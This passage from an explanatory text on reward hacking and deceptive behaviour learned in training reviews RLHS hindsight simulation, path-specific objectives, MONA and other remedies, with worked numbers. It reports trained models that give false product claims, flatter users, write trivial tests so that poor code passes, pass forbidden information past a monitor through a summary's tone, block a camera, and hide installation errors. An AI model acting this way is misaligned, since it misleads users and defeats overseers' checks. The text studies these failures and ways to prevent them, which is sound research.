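The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. The largest average shift in the measure of selection was 0.03, while dropping one unfavorable fact would have moved it by 0.33. But favorable facts became 4 to 17 percentage points more likely to come before unfavorable ones. The wording also moved toward the institution's goal by 0.15 to 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1. A model might describe a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

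A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with that phrase. A belief score could catch the slant, but only if it measures readers' beliefs about the conclusion that the slant affects. The product's price is known, but there is often no known answer to whether this reader should buy it. Giannouris and colleagues didn't measure readers' beliefs, so it is unclear how far these changes would mislead anyone.

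### Asking for ratings after the outcome

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that such ratings can mislead, and argues for collecting judgments over time. But waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to harmful ones would be unethical. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences instead. *Machine Bullshit* later examined the shopping assistants produced in the *RLHS* experiment.

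The idea rests on two ways of valuing a customer's choice. The foresight value is what the customer expects from it after talking to the assistant:

foresight value = Σ b(s) · U(s, choice).

Here b(s) is the customer's belief that the world is in state s, and U is how well the choice works out in that state. The hindsight value replaces the customer's belief with the probabilities of a world model, a system that predicts outcomes without seeing what the assistant said:

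hindsight value = Σ P(s) · U(s, choice).

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a particular model has a 20% chance of offering it. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and leaving without one is worth 0. If the assistant falsely claims that the model has 8K and the customer becomes 95% sure of it, the purchase has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, based on the customer's belief. Its expected hindsight value, based on the actual chance, is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. An honest answer that leads the customer to leave is worth 0, so it scores lower than the lie when ratings are based on foresight and higher when they are based on hindsight. The assistant can still affect the hindsight value, but only by changing what the customer does.

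Training with simulated hindsight works as follows:

1. A simulated customer asks the assistant about three products whose features only the assistant can see.
2. The customer buys one of them or leaves.
3. The world model simulates the outcome. With partial hindsight, the customer learns whether the purchase has the required feature.
4. The customer compares this service with a second store's.
5. The assistant trains on these comparisons in the same way as in ordinary RLHF.

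Liang and colleagues scored the true benefit to the customer as 0 for no purchase and −1 for an unsuitable one. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The table shows results for Llama-2-7b under two training methods, with ratings rescaled to a range of −1 to 1.

| Training method | When customers rated | Satisfaction | True benefit |
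|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with a reward model | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, with a reward model | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, without a reward model | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, without a reward model | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate ratings went on, customer satisfaction rose but true benefit fell. By the end, true benefit was below 0, the score customers would have got by walking out every time. When training used ratings given with hindsight, both rose. The same contrast appeared in restaurant and course recommendations.

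The researchers then tested the two kinds of assistant on 200 people, using Llama-3-8b.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before the outcome, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

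During training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customers and the outcomes. The world model doesn't have to be very accurate. When the small assistant's own model simulated the outcomes, true benefit still reached 0.12. Keeping the assistant's claims out of the simulation matters more. If the world model used the conversation as input and treated a false claim about 8K resolution as true, the simulated outcome would falsely confirm that claim.

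The simulated customers preferred the same store as most people did in all ten scenarios tested, and their purchases matched people's 95% of the time. The ten matches are encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few for a precise estimate, since all of them could easily match even if the true rate of agreement were only 80%. Majority votes also hide people who react differently from the rest. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tries to make simulated listeners more varied by training them to revise their beliefs as psychological models of people predict. In one of these models, listeners give evidence between half and one and a half times its proper weight. After evidence that favors a claim by 4 to 1, a perfect reasoner who started undecided would be 80% sure, while these listeners would be between 67% and 89% sure.

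Hindsight also has to reach far enough ahead. If each later step can bring between 0 and 1 point and counts for 90% as much as the step before, the whole future is worth at most 10 points. Liang and colleagues derive a bound showing that looking 10 steps ahead can miss up to 3.1 points, and looking 50 steps ahead less than 0.05. A shopper soon learns whether a television has 8K, but someone who takes bad career advice may never find out what a better answer would have brought. Even in the shopping study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so hindsight couldn't reveal that an assistant had talked them out of a good purchase.

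### Giving no credit for changing the evaluator

A reward can also leave out whatever the agent gains by changing the person. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method scores an action by asking what it would earn if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action:

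score(a) = U(a, Z_default),

where a is the action, U is the total reward, and Z_default is the delicate part of the world under the default.

In the simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push. Under the new objective, the designer calculates every reward as if the person were still on the path. The short way then earns nothing, so the agent gains nothing by pushing the person and goes the long way. It doesn't try to keep the person in place, though, and if they fall in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

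The researchers also simulated a system that recommends articles to users who grow more interested in whatever it shows them. They treated users' tastes as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service. The new objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in tastes, and it didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. So removing the incentive to change people is enough only if they are reasonably stable when nobody is trying to change them.

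The method requires someone to decide which things count as delicate, which is partly a moral choice, and to map how they affect everything else. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't generally determine the effects the method depends on. The designer usually has to simulate what would have happened.

Treating the evaluator's beliefs as delicate removes the agent's reward for honest explanations as well as misleading ones, which is a problem when the agent's job is to inform people. For example, a robot that bends its path to reveal its goal would gain nothing from doing so. The method suits a recommender that should leave people's views alone better than it suits a teacher.

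### Rewarding one step at a time

Some deception takes several steps, each of which looks harmless or pointless alone. For example, an agent might disable a sensor now and collect an undeserved reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), that removes the incentive for such plans.

Ordinary reinforcement learning picks each action to maximize the current reward plus all later ones. MONA picks it to maximize

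current reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer can see how each step is useful. But it gets no credit for a step that helps only by setting up a later trick the overseer didn't foresee.

In one test, a language model wrote checks for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those checks. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial checks and then a poor program that passed them. Programs from the model trained with MONA scored lower on the model's own checks and higher on a separate set it hadn't written, although both methods used the same rewards. In another test, the model summarized a document and then made a decision from the summary. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, it learned to pass along forbidden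 information through the summary's tone without alerting a monitor.

A third test used a simple grid where an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera is supposed to end the task after one box, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces this test and reports that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and 0% under MONA with an ideal overseer.

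The protection depends on not basing approval on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen copy of the model did next, the forbidden information reappeared in the summaries. They rank ways of building approval by how much each depends on outcomes. One of the safest is to have an overseer predict whether a step will help. At the other extreme, the overseer watches the whole task and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

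This conflicts with hindsight simulation, which improves ratings by showing evaluators outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hindsight encourages multi-step deception, and that developers of future superhuman systems would be safer relying on foresight. But they acknowledge that MONA can't fix sycophancy or other single-step tricks, and that the agent still gains by making an overseer think a step is better than it is. The shopping assistant's false claim about a television is one such trick. Ordinary RLHF on single replies also has a one-step horizon, and it still produces flattery. Hindsight therefore makes more sense for short advice whose outcomes are easy to check, and MONA for long tasks in which early steps can corrupt later evaluations.

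MONA's drawback is that it also keeps the agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. The researchers give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. In January 2025, they thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

### Changing who judges

The most direct remedy is to give the evaluator better information, as the white lines did in the robot hand's scene. Critics in a debate can do the same when they notice what the judge would miss. Checking takes extra work, and the remedy stops helping when the evaluator can no longer understand what they see.

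Adding evaluators helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three evaluators accepts a certain false answer 40% of the time, and the agent gets its reward only if all three accept. If their errors are independent, the agent gets the reward for that answer 6.4% of the time. If they always err together, it gets the reward 40% of the time.

Different evaluators seem to share the mistake of rewarding sycophancy. In one test in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), using a separate, public reward model to select training answers reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. Replacing people with automated judges doesn't necessarily help. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that if a judge's instructions describe supportiveness as validating users or avoiding conflict, training can increase agreement with users.

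A held-out evaluator grades the agent but never supplies its reward. In the programming test, the separate checks served this purpose and revealed a failure that did not show in the training score. This protection weakens if developers repeatedly choose the version with the best held-out score. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and the held-out score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top version will look about 3.7 points better than it is, on average. If the evaluator also has a consistent bias, this selection will favor versions that exploit it. Developers therefore need some evaluators that they rarely use.

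### Limiting how far training goes

RLHF penalizes a policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the base model. This penalty resembles the trust region in robot planning, which worked because small detours actually helped observers.

When the reward is biased from the start, even a small training step moves the model in the wrong direction. A stricter limit on how far training can move the model makes the change smaller but doesn't reverse it. The training objective that Liang and colleagues give for ordinary RLHF already contains such a limit, and their shopping assistant still ended up with a true benefit of −0.71. To reverse the change, the designer has to change the reward, for example with the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive.

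The hidden error shows the same problem. Suppose the reference model hides errors 10% of the time and otherwise logs them, and hiding looks 1 point better. Hiding rises to 23% at an optimization strength of 1 and to 94% at a strength of 5. A tight limit gives developers more time to notice, but it also limits whatever useful things the model would have learned from the reward.

### The hidden error under each remedy

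The table uses the same CUDA example throughout. For belief accuracy, the reward is the evaluator's approval plus three times the log score of their belief about whether an installation failed. For hindsight, a failed attempt leaves damage that the evaluator may run into later. Learning only that CUDA is missing wouldn't help, because the evaluator can already infer that from a silent log. The path-specific objective uses logging as its default action.

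| Remedy | Average reward for logging errors | Average reward for hiding them | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 4.5 | The assistant learns to hide errors. |
| Reward belief accuracy as well as approval | 3.5 | 3.46 | Someone must know which installations failed. With a weight below about 2.9, hiding still wins. |
| Rate after the damage appears | 3.5 | 3.0 | If less than two-thirds of hidden failures come to light, hiding still wins. |
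| Path-specific objective | 3.5 | 3.5 | Hiding gains nothing and loses nothing. The designer must simulate what the evaluator would have believed. |
| MONA, with an overseer who reads each command before it runs | 3.5 | 3.0 | The overseer must notice the instruction that discards errors. |
| MONA, with an immediate rating based on the log | 3.5 | 4.5 | One command both installs CUDA and hides the error, so there is no later step to ignore. |
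| Evaluator who reads the commands as well as the log | 3.5 | 3.0 | Reading everything takes time and expertise. |
| Second evaluator who reads the same log | 3.5 | 4.5 | Both evaluators miss the same failures. |
| Held-out evaluator who reads the commands | 3.5 | 4.5 | The assistant still learns to hide errors, but developers can find out before release. |
| Limit on departure from the reference policy | 3.5 | 4.5 | Hiding spreads more slowly. |
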